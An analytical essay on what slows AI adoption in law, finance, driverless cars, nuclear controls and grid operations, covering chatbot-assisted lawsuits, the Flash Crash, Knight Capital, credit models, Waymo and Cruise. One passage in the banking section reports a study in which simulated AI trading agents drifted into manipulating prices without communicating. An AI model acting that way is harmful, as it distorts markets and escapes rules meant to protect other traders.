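*Y*ᵣ is what the person expects to get with a lawyer, *Y*ₚ is what they expect to get alone, and *c* is the cost of doing the work themselves. Suppose a lawyer's price, *p*, is $5,000. A woman expects to get $4,000 less without a lawyer and values her own time and trouble at $2,000, so *V* is $6,000 and she hires the lawyer. If a chatbot reduces the expected loss to $3,500 and the time and trouble to $1,000, *V* falls to $4,500 and she files alone. Licensing rules that keep prices high can also lead people to file alone, because they raise *p*.

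However, AI also brings in people who wouldn't have sued at all, and they seem to outnumber those who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson found 2,271 more self-represented cases in an average quarter after ChatGPT's release than before, but only 1,017 fewer cases with lawyers. Even if all of those 1,017 cases had become self-represented ones, they would account for less than half of the increase. Shah and Levy found no fall in cases with lawyers.

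If local licensing rules were driving people to chatbots, self-represented filings should have risen less in states with looser rules. Shah and Levy found that these filings exceeded their pre-AI peak in 2025 in all but six states. This is weak evidence that differences between states' rules don't play a large role, and comparing Utah and Arizona with their neighbours would be a better test. It is even weaker evidence about the effect of the basic ban on unlicensed advice, because nearly every state has one.

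Self-represented litigants face some supervision, but only after they file. Rule 11 applies to them too, and the judge and the other side read what they submit. Their penalties are lighter because they have no licence to lose. By March 2026, American courts had fined at least 24 of them over their use of AI, according to Bloomberg Law. Nobody checks the advice a chatbot gives to someone who then decides not to sue, or who signs a bad settlement, because no court sees it. Firms like Garfield.Law could bring some of those people back under supervision if they can compete with a free chatbot on price.

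## Banks, lenders and trading algorithms

American regulators have treated trading software much as courts treat lawyers' use of AI, usually stepping in only after something has gone wrong. Firms could switch on a new program without anyone's permission. Credit models are harder to change, because supervisors expect a bank to have evidence that a model works, and the law entitles a refused applicant to an explanation. Finance therefore has examples of both fast and slow adoption, sometimes inside the same bank.

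### How trading programs took over

In 2001 researchers at IBM had people and trading programs buy and sell against each other in laboratory auctions, and the programs earned about 20 per cent more. That makes 2001 a reasonable date for when programs became capable of simple, fast trading. The research firm TABB Group estimated that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, accounted for about a fifth of American share trading in 2005 and about 60 per cent in 2009. If half of all trading counts as routine use, the lag was seven or eight years. Other investors also benefited, as Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found in 2011 that algorithmic trading had made the shares of large companies cheaper to trade.

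On 6 May 2010, an already nervous market fell and recovered so quickly that the episode became known as the Flash Crash. A mutual fund company had started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. According to a joint report by the US share and futures regulators, the company's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

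That rule assumes that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. If traders exchange 100,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. But high-frequency traders were buying and selling the same contracts among themselves within seconds, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. If this doubled the volume, the program would sell 18,000 contracts into a market with no more demand than before. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

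The futures fell 3 per cent in four minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares, where many automated traders had shut down. Some orders were filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, so some shares in large companies sold for a cent and others for $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level just before the crash, but less extreme trades stood, including sales at half price.

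The cause of the 2010 flash crash is still in dispute. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders didn't start it but made it worse.

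Regulators acted within weeks. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 a system of moving price limits replaced this circuit breaker, and the threshold for the first market-wide halt dropped from a 10 per cent fall to 7 per cent. Trading stopped four times under the new threshold in March 2020.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, also required brokers to install automatic checks that block mistaken or oversized orders before they reach an exchange. It proposed this market-access rule in January 2010, before the crash, and adopted it that November.

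The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, violated it. On 1 August 2012, Knight was running new software that a technician had copied to only seven of its eight servers. The software reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. On the eighth server, the setting still switched it on. Power Peg split large orders into small ones, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that stopped it when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders.

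In 45 minutes, Knight Capital's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million. Staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight survived only because investors put in $400 million, and it merged with a rival the next year. The SEC fined it $12 million in the first case under the market-access rule, which had not ensured that Knight's controls worked.

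### Why credit models change slowly

Lenders automated credit decisions decades ago with scorecards, which add up points for things like past payments and current debts. They have been much slower to replace scorecards with machine learning. In 2010 Khandani, Kim and Lo applied machine learning to a large bank's customer records and estimated that the bank could have saved 6 to 25 per cent of its losses by using the forecasts to cut credit limits in time.

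New credit scores have been slow to reach mortgage lending. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, relied for about two decades on old versions of the FICO credit score. A competitor, VantageScore 4.0, came out in 2017 and used machine learning to score people with little recent credit history. It was designed for lending decisions, but the companies' regulator did not approve it until October 2022 and did not announce that lenders could use it until July 2025, eight years after its release.

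The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. A lender can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low. With a scorecard, the reasons are easy to find. If an applicant lost 40 points for high card balances, 25 for a missed payment and 5 for a short credit history, the main reasons are the balances and the missed payment.

Machine-learning models can combine facts in ways that make the reasons less obvious. Suppose that high debt and a recent job change each have no effect alone but together take 60 points off a score. A common method, the Shapley value, averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added:

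$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-60) = -30$$

The job change also gets −30. Both numbers are correct by the method's definition, but they could mislead the applicant, who would get all 60 points back by fixing either problem.

Banks also have to manage model risk, the danger of losing money or harming customers because a model is wrong or misused. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval and have enough influence to get it changed. These validators check the theory and data behind a model, monitor how it runs and compare its forecasts with what happened.

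A model might predict that 2 per cent of 10,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default. If defaults were independent, the number would typically vary by about √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 14. If 260 people defaulted, the excess of 60 would be more than four times the typical variation and would need an explanation. But the bank's validator might wait two years for the result, whereas a trading firm can find out within hours whether a new program lost money. A recession could also cause the same excess, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

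JPMorgan's loss of about $6 billion in the 2012 "London Whale" trades shows how model validation can fail. The bank's reviewers had approved a new model for measuring a trading portfolio's risk, although staff ran it by copying data between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look half as volatile. The reviewers had little independence in practice, because the traders had pressed for quick approval.

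Validation may have slowed lenders more than the duty to give reasons. Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess borrowers, began arranging loans in 2014. In 2019 the federal consumer finance regulator reported that, in the company's tests, Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower. The duty to give reasons applied to Upstart's loans too and hadn't stopped it. But Upstart was a new company with no old models to replace, which could also explain its speed.

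On 17 April 2026 American supervisors replaced SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's promise that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism." Supervisors now have less power to make banks keep their validation teams, though banks may do so because bad models cost them money.

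The guidance still covers ordinary machine learning but explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore applies to a statistical model that scores loan applications but not to a language model that reads them. A lender that uses either one to refuse a loan must still give the applicant reasons.

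### What British firms report

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers and markets, survey firms about AI every two years. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the latest results, published on 26 October. The 2024 figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and, for cloud suppliers, CMS's *BoE/FCA*.

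| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Generative AI's share of AI uses | 17% (foundation models) | 56% |
| AI uses supplied by outside companies | 33% | 39% |
| Outside companies' share of the most important AI systems | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest suppliers' share of reported cloud relationships | 73% | 79% (cloud and computing) |

The regulators warn against overinterpreting the changes, because different firms answered and the scope of the questions changed. Only 196 firms responded in 2026, and 105 completed the full survey. Respondents also seem to be ahead of the sector in adopting AI. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a separate survey from early 2025 in which only 21 per cent of financial and real estate firms had adopted AI.

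The 2 per cent figures for autonomy in the two surveys measure different things. The 2024 figure is the share of AI uses that made decisions with no human involvement. The 2026 figure is the share of firms, about two of 105, that had deployed agents with broad autonomy. An agent here is an AI system that can take a series of actions towards a goal. Eighty per cent of the firms had agents that support people's decisions, 46 per cent had agents that act within fixed rules, and 22 per cent had agents that need approval only for certain actions.

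Most AI agents help staff write code or do office work. No more than 9 per cent of firms expected to use them within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which more than half of firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21 per cent had moved past the pilot stage.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Large trading firms have used algorithms for years, so the restriction presumably applies to newer models choosing what to buy or sell, not to programs that carry out a person's or an older model's decision.

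### The same few suppliers

Reliance on the same outside supplier makes banks more likely to suffer failures at the same time. Suppose ten banks each depend on a system with a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. If the systems come from ten independent suppliers, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. If the banks share one supplier's system, it is 1 per cent. The average number of banks affected and the risk to each bank are the same in both cases, so a bank that examines only its own risk would miss the danger of a joint failure.

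In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at banks and airlines. An update from an AI supplier could cause a subtler problem by making many banks misjudge the same risk at once. Banks would struggle to notice because, according to 凤凰网, only 24 per cent of the British firms surveyed said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

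The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, examined this dependence in October 2025. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the board considered authorities to be at an "early stage" of monitoring AI, with poor data on shared suppliers and on firms whose models might move markets together. In 2026 the board recommended 12 practices for firms. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) notes that the consultation version created no new international standards.

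### Waiting to see

In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee accused the FCA and the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach. The committee wanted stress tests for market shocks set off by AI, and FCA guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and on how well senior managers must understand their systems (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Bank rejected the description in April, saying it was already running simulations, including tests of whether AI agents would herd by buying and selling together (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). One of its projects, Logos, puts AI portfolio managers in simulated markets.

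Supervisors who test trading programs separately could miss problems that arise when the programs interact. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton study in which simulated AI trading programs repeatedly reacted to each other and drifted into manipulating prices without communicating. Laws against price-fixing mostly target agreements, and these programs had made none.

In July, Sheldon Mills's review of retail finance for the FCA identified the regulator's central challenge as balancing customers' ability to delegate with control of autonomous systems, CIO Dive reported. In late November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what the regulator expects of firms and technology companies that build or deploy financial agents.

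The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, also considered agents that month. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee found little use of them so far in the functions the system depends on most. But it warned that agents could move deposits and investments faster than banks or regulators could respond, even if every agent worked as intended. Depositors have already moved money at close to that speed without agents, withdrawing $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023.

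The Bank can fairly reply to its critics that nobody has yet given agents much power in critical systems, and that a rule written in 2024 might have fitted the wrong technology. But its surveys are too infrequent. High-frequency trading grew from about a fifth of American share trading to about 60 per cent in four years, which would span only two rounds of the Bank's survey. There could also be little time to prepare for agents that trade or make payments, because the software already exists and many firms have installed it for other work.

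### What predicts speed

Private gain explains much of the difference between trading and lending. A trading firm keeps the profit from a faster program and can measure it the same day. A lender also gains from a better model, but over the life of its loans and after paying for validation.

How easily a mistake can be reversed also matters. Knight could stop its program and sell the unwanted shares, although this cost it about a third of its capital. A bank that has lent money to the wrong people can't quickly get it back, and a person it wrongly refused may already have lost the house. Similarly, staff can ignore an agent's bad suggestion, but a bank may be unable to recover a payment that an agent sent to a fraudster. This fits the gap between the 80 per cent of firms that use agents for advice and the at most 9 per cent that expect to let them trade, pay or approve.

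The effect of who bears the loss is less simple. When losses fall on strangers, as in the Flash Crash, they do little to slow the firms that cause them, and controls come afterwards. When losses fall on applicants with legal rights, a lender has to prepare before it starts using an algorithm. When losses fall on the firm itself, managers become careful once they have seen what can happen, which is probably one reason the big trading firms still don't let AI choose trades, even though no law forbids it. These explanations rest on a few cases from one industry, and trading also had the advantage of being done entirely on computers.

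Agents that make payments for customers will probably spread slowly through banks, because most of the gain goes to the customer, mistakes are hard to reverse, and the Financial Policy Committee considers liability and compensation unresolved. But customers can use agents their bank didn't choose, and some banks have already restricted outside agents' access to accounts.

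## Driverless cars, power plants and grid control

Driverless cars took far longer to arrive than their makers promised, mainly because the cars weren't good enough for most of the past twenty years. Regulators also caused some delays, and more recently companies have needed time to build cars and depots. Nuclear power is closer to a pure case of delay caused by slow institutions. A British reactor was using a computer-based safety system about 16 years before an American utility fitted a full one to an old plant.

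### From a desert race to paying passengers

In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was first to cross 142 miles of desert within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best travelled 7.5 miles. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2007, according to DARPA (2014), six of 11 teams completed a course in a staged city, where their vehicles had to drive in moving traffic and obey traffic laws.

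It would be easy to take 2007 as the capability date for city driving. But the course was only about 60 miles long, and people usually drive much further than that without hurting anyone. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, estimates that human drivers in the areas it serves have 3.77 crashes with an injury per million miles, and 0.21 with a serious injury or death. The arithmetic from Utah's prescription trial gives the number of miles *m* that a fleet would have to drive without any such crash to show that it beats a human rate of *r*:

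$$m \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

To provide evidence of its safety, a driverless fleet needs to cover about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, or about 14 million without a serious one. A fleet that has even a few crashes needs more. Here too, companies need approval to collect the evidence that approval requires. They got round this by testing with a person behind the wheel, then removing that person in one small area at a time.

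Google started its self-driving car project in January 2009 with engineers from the DARPA races, and turned it into Waymo in 2016. In October 2020 Waymo opened rides without a driver to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Getting permission can't explain much of that wait, because Arizona's governor had invited companies to test there in 2015 and the state required very little of them. Phoenix also has wide roads and dry weather, and Waymo opened driverless rides later in San Francisco, where driving is much harder.

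| Date | Step | Main obstacle at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | No vehicle finishes DARPA's desert race | The system |
| 2007 | Six vehicles finish a course in a staged city | The system |
| 2009 | Google starts its project | The system |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public near Phoenix | The system, in harder cities |
| August 2023 | California lets Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at all hours in San Francisco | Permission, until then |
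| October 2023 | California suspends Cruise | The system, then permission |
| November 2025 | Waymo offers freeway rides in California | The system |
| August 2026 | A second Californian regulator approves Waymo's larger area | Permission, until then |
| November 2026 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways | The system, then permission |

### Forecasts that missed in both directions

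The roboticist Rodney Brooks has tracked the accuracy of driverless-car forecasts since 2018. He lists 20 forecasts by executives, most of them from around 2017. Eighteen were due to come true by the end of 2025, and according to Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, none did.

The executives were often forecasting something harder to achieve than what exists now. In 2017 a "self-driving car" usually meant one that a family could buy and send anywhere. Waymo instead runs taxis inside areas it has mapped in advance, with people on call to help. A forecast of this more limited service would have been much more accurate.

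Brooks was partly too pessimistic about driverless taxis. In January 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, though he objected that remote staff were helping the cars. His prediction that fifty of the hundred biggest American cities won't have such services before 2028 looks safe. In the summer, Brooks (2026) pointed out in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that for it to fail, Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027 after doubling its number of cities in 2026.

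### Why Cruise stopped

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car couldn't stop in time and drove over her, then dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended all of Cruise's driverless operations that month, amid conflicting accounts of whether the company had at first withheld the video of the dragging.

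The suspension was a regulator's decision, but I'd be misleading the reader to file the case under permission alone.

<!-- Correction to the last sentence above. It should read: "The suspension was a regulator's decision, but permission alone doesn't explain the case." -->

The car had failed to check what was under it before moving, as a human driver would have done. Waymo, operating in the same city under the same regulators, kept its permits and continued to grow. General Motors, which had put $8.2 billion into Cruise since 2017, cut its spending within weeks and closed the service in December 2024.

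The suspension also revealed how much help the cars had been getting. Brooks (2024) quotes a *New York Times* report that Cruise had 1.5 workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive replied that the figure included every request for help, that many requests resolved themselves, and that staff were assisting 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Waymo's cars in California needed help about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. The two companies probably counted differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

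Remote help can also fail when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm, and these came in faster than staff could answer them. Stopped cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service.

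### Half a million rides a week

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It operates in 13 areas according to Aguilar Prieto (2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), or 14 cities according to Compton (2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Most of the service is in a few cities. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver (Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

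The fleet has roughly 4,000 cars, so each gives about 18 rides a day. Carrying ten times as many people would take about ten times as many cars, plus the depots to charge and clean them, which would be expensive. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. The division has other businesses, and much of Waymo's spending goes on expansion, so the cost of a ride can't be worked out from the loss. But a capability date requires a system to be as cheap as the people it replaces, and Waymo hasn't shown that yet.

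State data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, show that Waymo's cars in California drove 18 per cent more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 per cent fewer rides. Since 47.9 per cent of the miles had no passenger, a shortage of cars wasn't the problem last summer. Rides recovered to a record 1.53 million in September. Hubbard suggests that the fleet had grown faster than demand, that cars were preparing for new areas, or that a pause in freeway service had left cars poorly distributed.

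Amazon's Zoox makes vehicles without steering wheels, so it needed a federal exemption before it could charge for rides. It got one in July 2026. Funk (2026) reports in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* that the exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles over two years, and that Zoox still needs state and local approval. Amazon hopes eventually to build 10,000 vehicles a year, so regulatory limits could constrain Zoox well before manufacturing capacity does.

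### What the crash figures cover

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with an injury over the same distance, while its cars had about 180, or 82 per cent fewer. They also had 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, which works out at about 3 instead of 57.

This is Waymo's own analysis, but it uses public crash reports that federal law requires. The comparison is also stricter because Waymo didn't adjust the human figure for serious crashes to account for those not reported to the police. The advantage varies a lot by place and type of crash. Injury crashes were 90 per cent lower in San Francisco and 65 per cent lower in Los Angeles, where the human rate is much lower. Rear-end crashes were only 48 per cent lower, possibly because a car can do little to stop the driver behind from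 hitting it.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so miles driven two years ago may be a poor guide to today's cars. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be far safer than human drivers before the public accepts them everywhere. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped. The most important gap for events this autumn is that the human benchmarks exclude freeways.

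### Freeways and construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, after years of testing. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides everywhere because its cars were handling construction zones badly. The day before, it had stopped all service in four southern cities after cars drove into floodwater (SFist, 2026). In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars. Their driving system could enter an active construction zone at speed, either because it missed the closure signs or because it gave priority to avoiding something else (American Bazaar, 2026).

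Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to drive around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the ban will last until the company shows it has fixed the problem.

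Waymo formally lacks permission to carry riders on those freeways, but the fault in its driving system better explains why it doesn't. It also stopped freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where the ban doesn't apply, and it had already tried once to fix the same fault and failed. A forecaster who looked only at the legal record would see a regulator blocking a car that crashes 82 per cent less than people do, but that figure includes no human freeway driving.

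Waymo's expansion within California is a better example of a delay caused by the approval process. Companies need approval from the DMV to run driverless cars and from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in them. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* shows that the DMV approved a much larger area, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. The commission approved it in mid-August 2026, almost nine months later, and Waymo opened in San Diego within about three weeks. Waymo may have needed some of those nine months for testing, so they are an upper limit on the delay caused by the second approval.

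Driverless trucks faced a longer delay. Aurora, a trucking company, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, when California still banned driverless vehicles of that size. California did not lift the ban until 2026, under rules that also set new standards for remote staff, as described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

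Rollouts in new cities seem to be getting faster. In Dallas, Waymo carried only invited riders for about six months before it opened to everyone in August 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In San Diego, that stage took about six weeks.

None of this evidence shows when driverless cars will affect transport as a whole. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, or about 133 million a year at that rate. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for less than one mile in 2,000. A city's taxi drivers may notice the effects much sooner than that share suggests.

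### Digital controls in nuclear plants

Most American reactors date from the 1970s and 1980s, and their safety systems used analogue electronics. The most important of these, the reactor protection system, monitors measurements such as pressure and temperature and shuts the reactor down if they leave the safe range. Digital versions can test themselves and don't drift out of adjustment, and spare parts for the analogue ones are getting hard to find.

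Sizewell B in England started up in 1995 with a computer-based protection system and a separate hard-wired one as backup. Some American plants had used digital calculators for part of their protection systems since 1978, and many later installed digital controls for turbines and other equipment not needed for safety. But Oconee in South Carolina was the first of them to replace its old protection system with a fully digital one, in 2011.

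The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had approved the supplier's system for general use in 2000. In 2005 Duke Energy, which owns Oconee, applied to install it, then withdrew the application and applied again in 2008. The NRC approved the change in 2010, and the first of the three reactors restarted with the new system in spring 2011.

A nuclear plant can make many changes without asking the NRC first. Its engineers work through eight questions, such as whether the change makes a malfunction noticeably more likely, or could cause a kind of malfunction that the original safety analysis didn't consider. If any answer is yes, the plant needs a licence amendment. The utility submits a design and safety analysis, the NRC publishes a notice so that people can ask for a hearing, and NRC staff question the utility and inspect the supplier's work. After approval, the plant usually waits to install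 the equipment until a refuelling shutdown, which comes every 18 to 24 months.

Software tends to fail the question about new kinds of malfunction. A protection system typically has four separate channels, and any two can shut the reactor down, so it fails only if at least three channels fail. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of that is tiny:

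$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4 \approx 4 \times 10^{-9}$$

But if all four channels run the same program, one bug could disable them together. Even if the chance of that happening when the system is needed is only one in 100,000, it is 2,500 times the figure above, and adding more channels won't reduce it. Ten banks relying on one supplier have the same problem. Engineers usually add a backup that works differently, as at Sizewell B, but this costs money and gives the regulator more to review.

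The review can be quicker. In 2018 the NRC introduced a route that lets it approve a design before the supplier has finished building and testing it. Waterford, a plant in Louisiana, applied through this route in 2020 to replace its digital calculators and got approval in about 13 months. Diablo Canyon in California waited about five years under the older process, and during that time its owner announced plans to close the plant.

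Only a handful of plants have applied since 2018, which suggests that paperwork isn't the whole explanation. A new protection system lowers maintenance costs but doesn't make a reactor produce more electricity, and its owner has to pay for the design, the review and perhaps a longer shutdown. While the old electronics still work, waiting is often reasonable. New plants have no old electronics to keep, and the reactors that opened at Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 had digital safety systems from the start.

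### Where grid operators use AI

Grid operators have to match supply to demand from second to second, so they need to forecast wind, sunshine and demand. They routinely use machine learning to do this. Britain's operator, for example, uses solar forecasts that the nonprofit Open Climate Fix makes from satellite images of clouds. A bad forecast costs money, but operators already hold power stations in reserve because forecasts are never perfect. They can also compare a new forecast with the old one for months before relying on it.

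Operators have also begun to use AI in connection studies, which assess whether the grid can take a new power station or data centre and who should pay for upgrades. American projects completed in 2023 had typically waited about five years from their first connection request. In 2025 PJM, which runs the grid for 13 eastern states and Washington, announced a project with Google to speed up this work. Engineers can check the results before construction starts. Projects still need transformers and power lines, though, so the total wait may fall by much less than the study time.

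Grid operators have been very reluctant to let a learned model control power stations in real time. Conventional software already adjusts the stations every few seconds and chooses the cheapest safe mix every few minutes, but it follows explicit equations that engineers can inspect. American rules also require certified people in the control room, though the rules don't prohibit software from advising them.

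The blackout of August 2003 helps explain the reluctance. Alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working, and the staff didn't realise for more than an hour that lines were failing. The failure then spread within minutes and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time could still be a bad choice for grid control. Since 2019 the French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which AI agents manage a simulated grid. Some do it well, but a simulation includes only the emergencies that its designers thought of.

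### Patches and attackers

Even repairs are slow to reach certified systems, because updating software in a power plant or a hospital can break something that worked. In 2008 an engineer updated a computer on the office network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The restart wiped data that the control system relied on, safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water, and the reactor shut down for two days.

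Attackers can risk breaking things, and they don't need approval for their tools. They can also find a flaw by comparing a program before and after it is patched. The security company Mandiant estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. Defenders are slower. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in equipment such as firewalls, and fully fixed only about 54 per cent of them within the year.

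The rules for the North American grid allow more time than that. A utility has 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan for limiting the risk in some other way. The time a system is exposed is roughly the time to install a patch minus the time to exploit the flaw:

$$E = t_{\text{install}} - t_{\text{exploit}} = 70 - 5 = 65 \text{ days}$$

If AI cut the attackers' time from five days to one, exposure would rise only from 65 days to 69. Halving the time to install a patch would cut it to 30. For any single flaw, then, installation time matters much more than attackers' speed. The greater danger from AI is probably the number of flaws it finds. If it finds five times as many, the same engineers will have five times as many patches to test, and installing them may take longer than 70 days.

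AI can also write patches. In the 2025 final of a DARPA competition, teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. This helps a company that updates its website every day much more than it helps a utility, because writing the patch was never the slow part of a utility's repairs.

The law is a smaller obstacle to patching hospital devices than it might seem. Since 2016 the FDA has told device makers that they usually don't need its review for a change that only improves security. Patches are delayed mostly because makers test them on old equipment and hospitals can't easily take a scanner out of use. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, and thousands of appointments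 were cancelled.

Nuclear plants can often wait, because their safety systems are not connected to the internet. Hospitals connect their scanners and record systems so that doctors can see the results, and attackers can use the same connections to get in.

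## What the cases share and where they differ

Four claims come up often in discussions of slow AI adoption: regulation causes the lag, the cause is institutional rather than technical, the lag has a typical length, and nobody can do much to shorten it. Each claim fits some of the cases from medicine, law, finance and infrastructure and fails for others.

| Case | Capability date | Permission date | First use | Latest figure for use | Main cause of delay |
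|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI eye exams, US | 2016, for the best systems | April 2018 | 2018 | 58.6 exams per 100,000 diabetic patients (2023) | Unclear: poor fit with clinics, cost, low awareness |
| Reading a whole scan, US | Not reached by the narrow tools on sale | None without a physician | None | 48% of radiologists used some AI (2024) | Narrow tools, then the sign-off rule |
| Prescription renewals, Utah | Unknown | October 2025 | December 2025 | Still in a phase for 250 patients (summer 2026) | Permission, then caution or low demand |
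| Sepsis alerts, US | After first use | None needed | 2018 | 731 hospitals on the second version (August 2025) | No delay in use |
| AI scribes, US | Disputed | None needed | By 2023 | 62.6% of hospitals with Epic's records (June 2025) | Small time savings |
| Legal research, US | About late 2025 | None needed | By 2023 | 47% of lawyers at firms use AI three or more times a week (January 2026) | No delay in use; hourly billing slows impact |
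| High-speed share trading, US | 2001 | None needed | By 2005 | About 60% of share trading (2009) | Time to build the systems |
| Newer credit score for mortgages, US | 2017 at the latest | October 2022, usable from July 2025 | 2025 at the earliest | Open to lenders since July 2025 | Permission |
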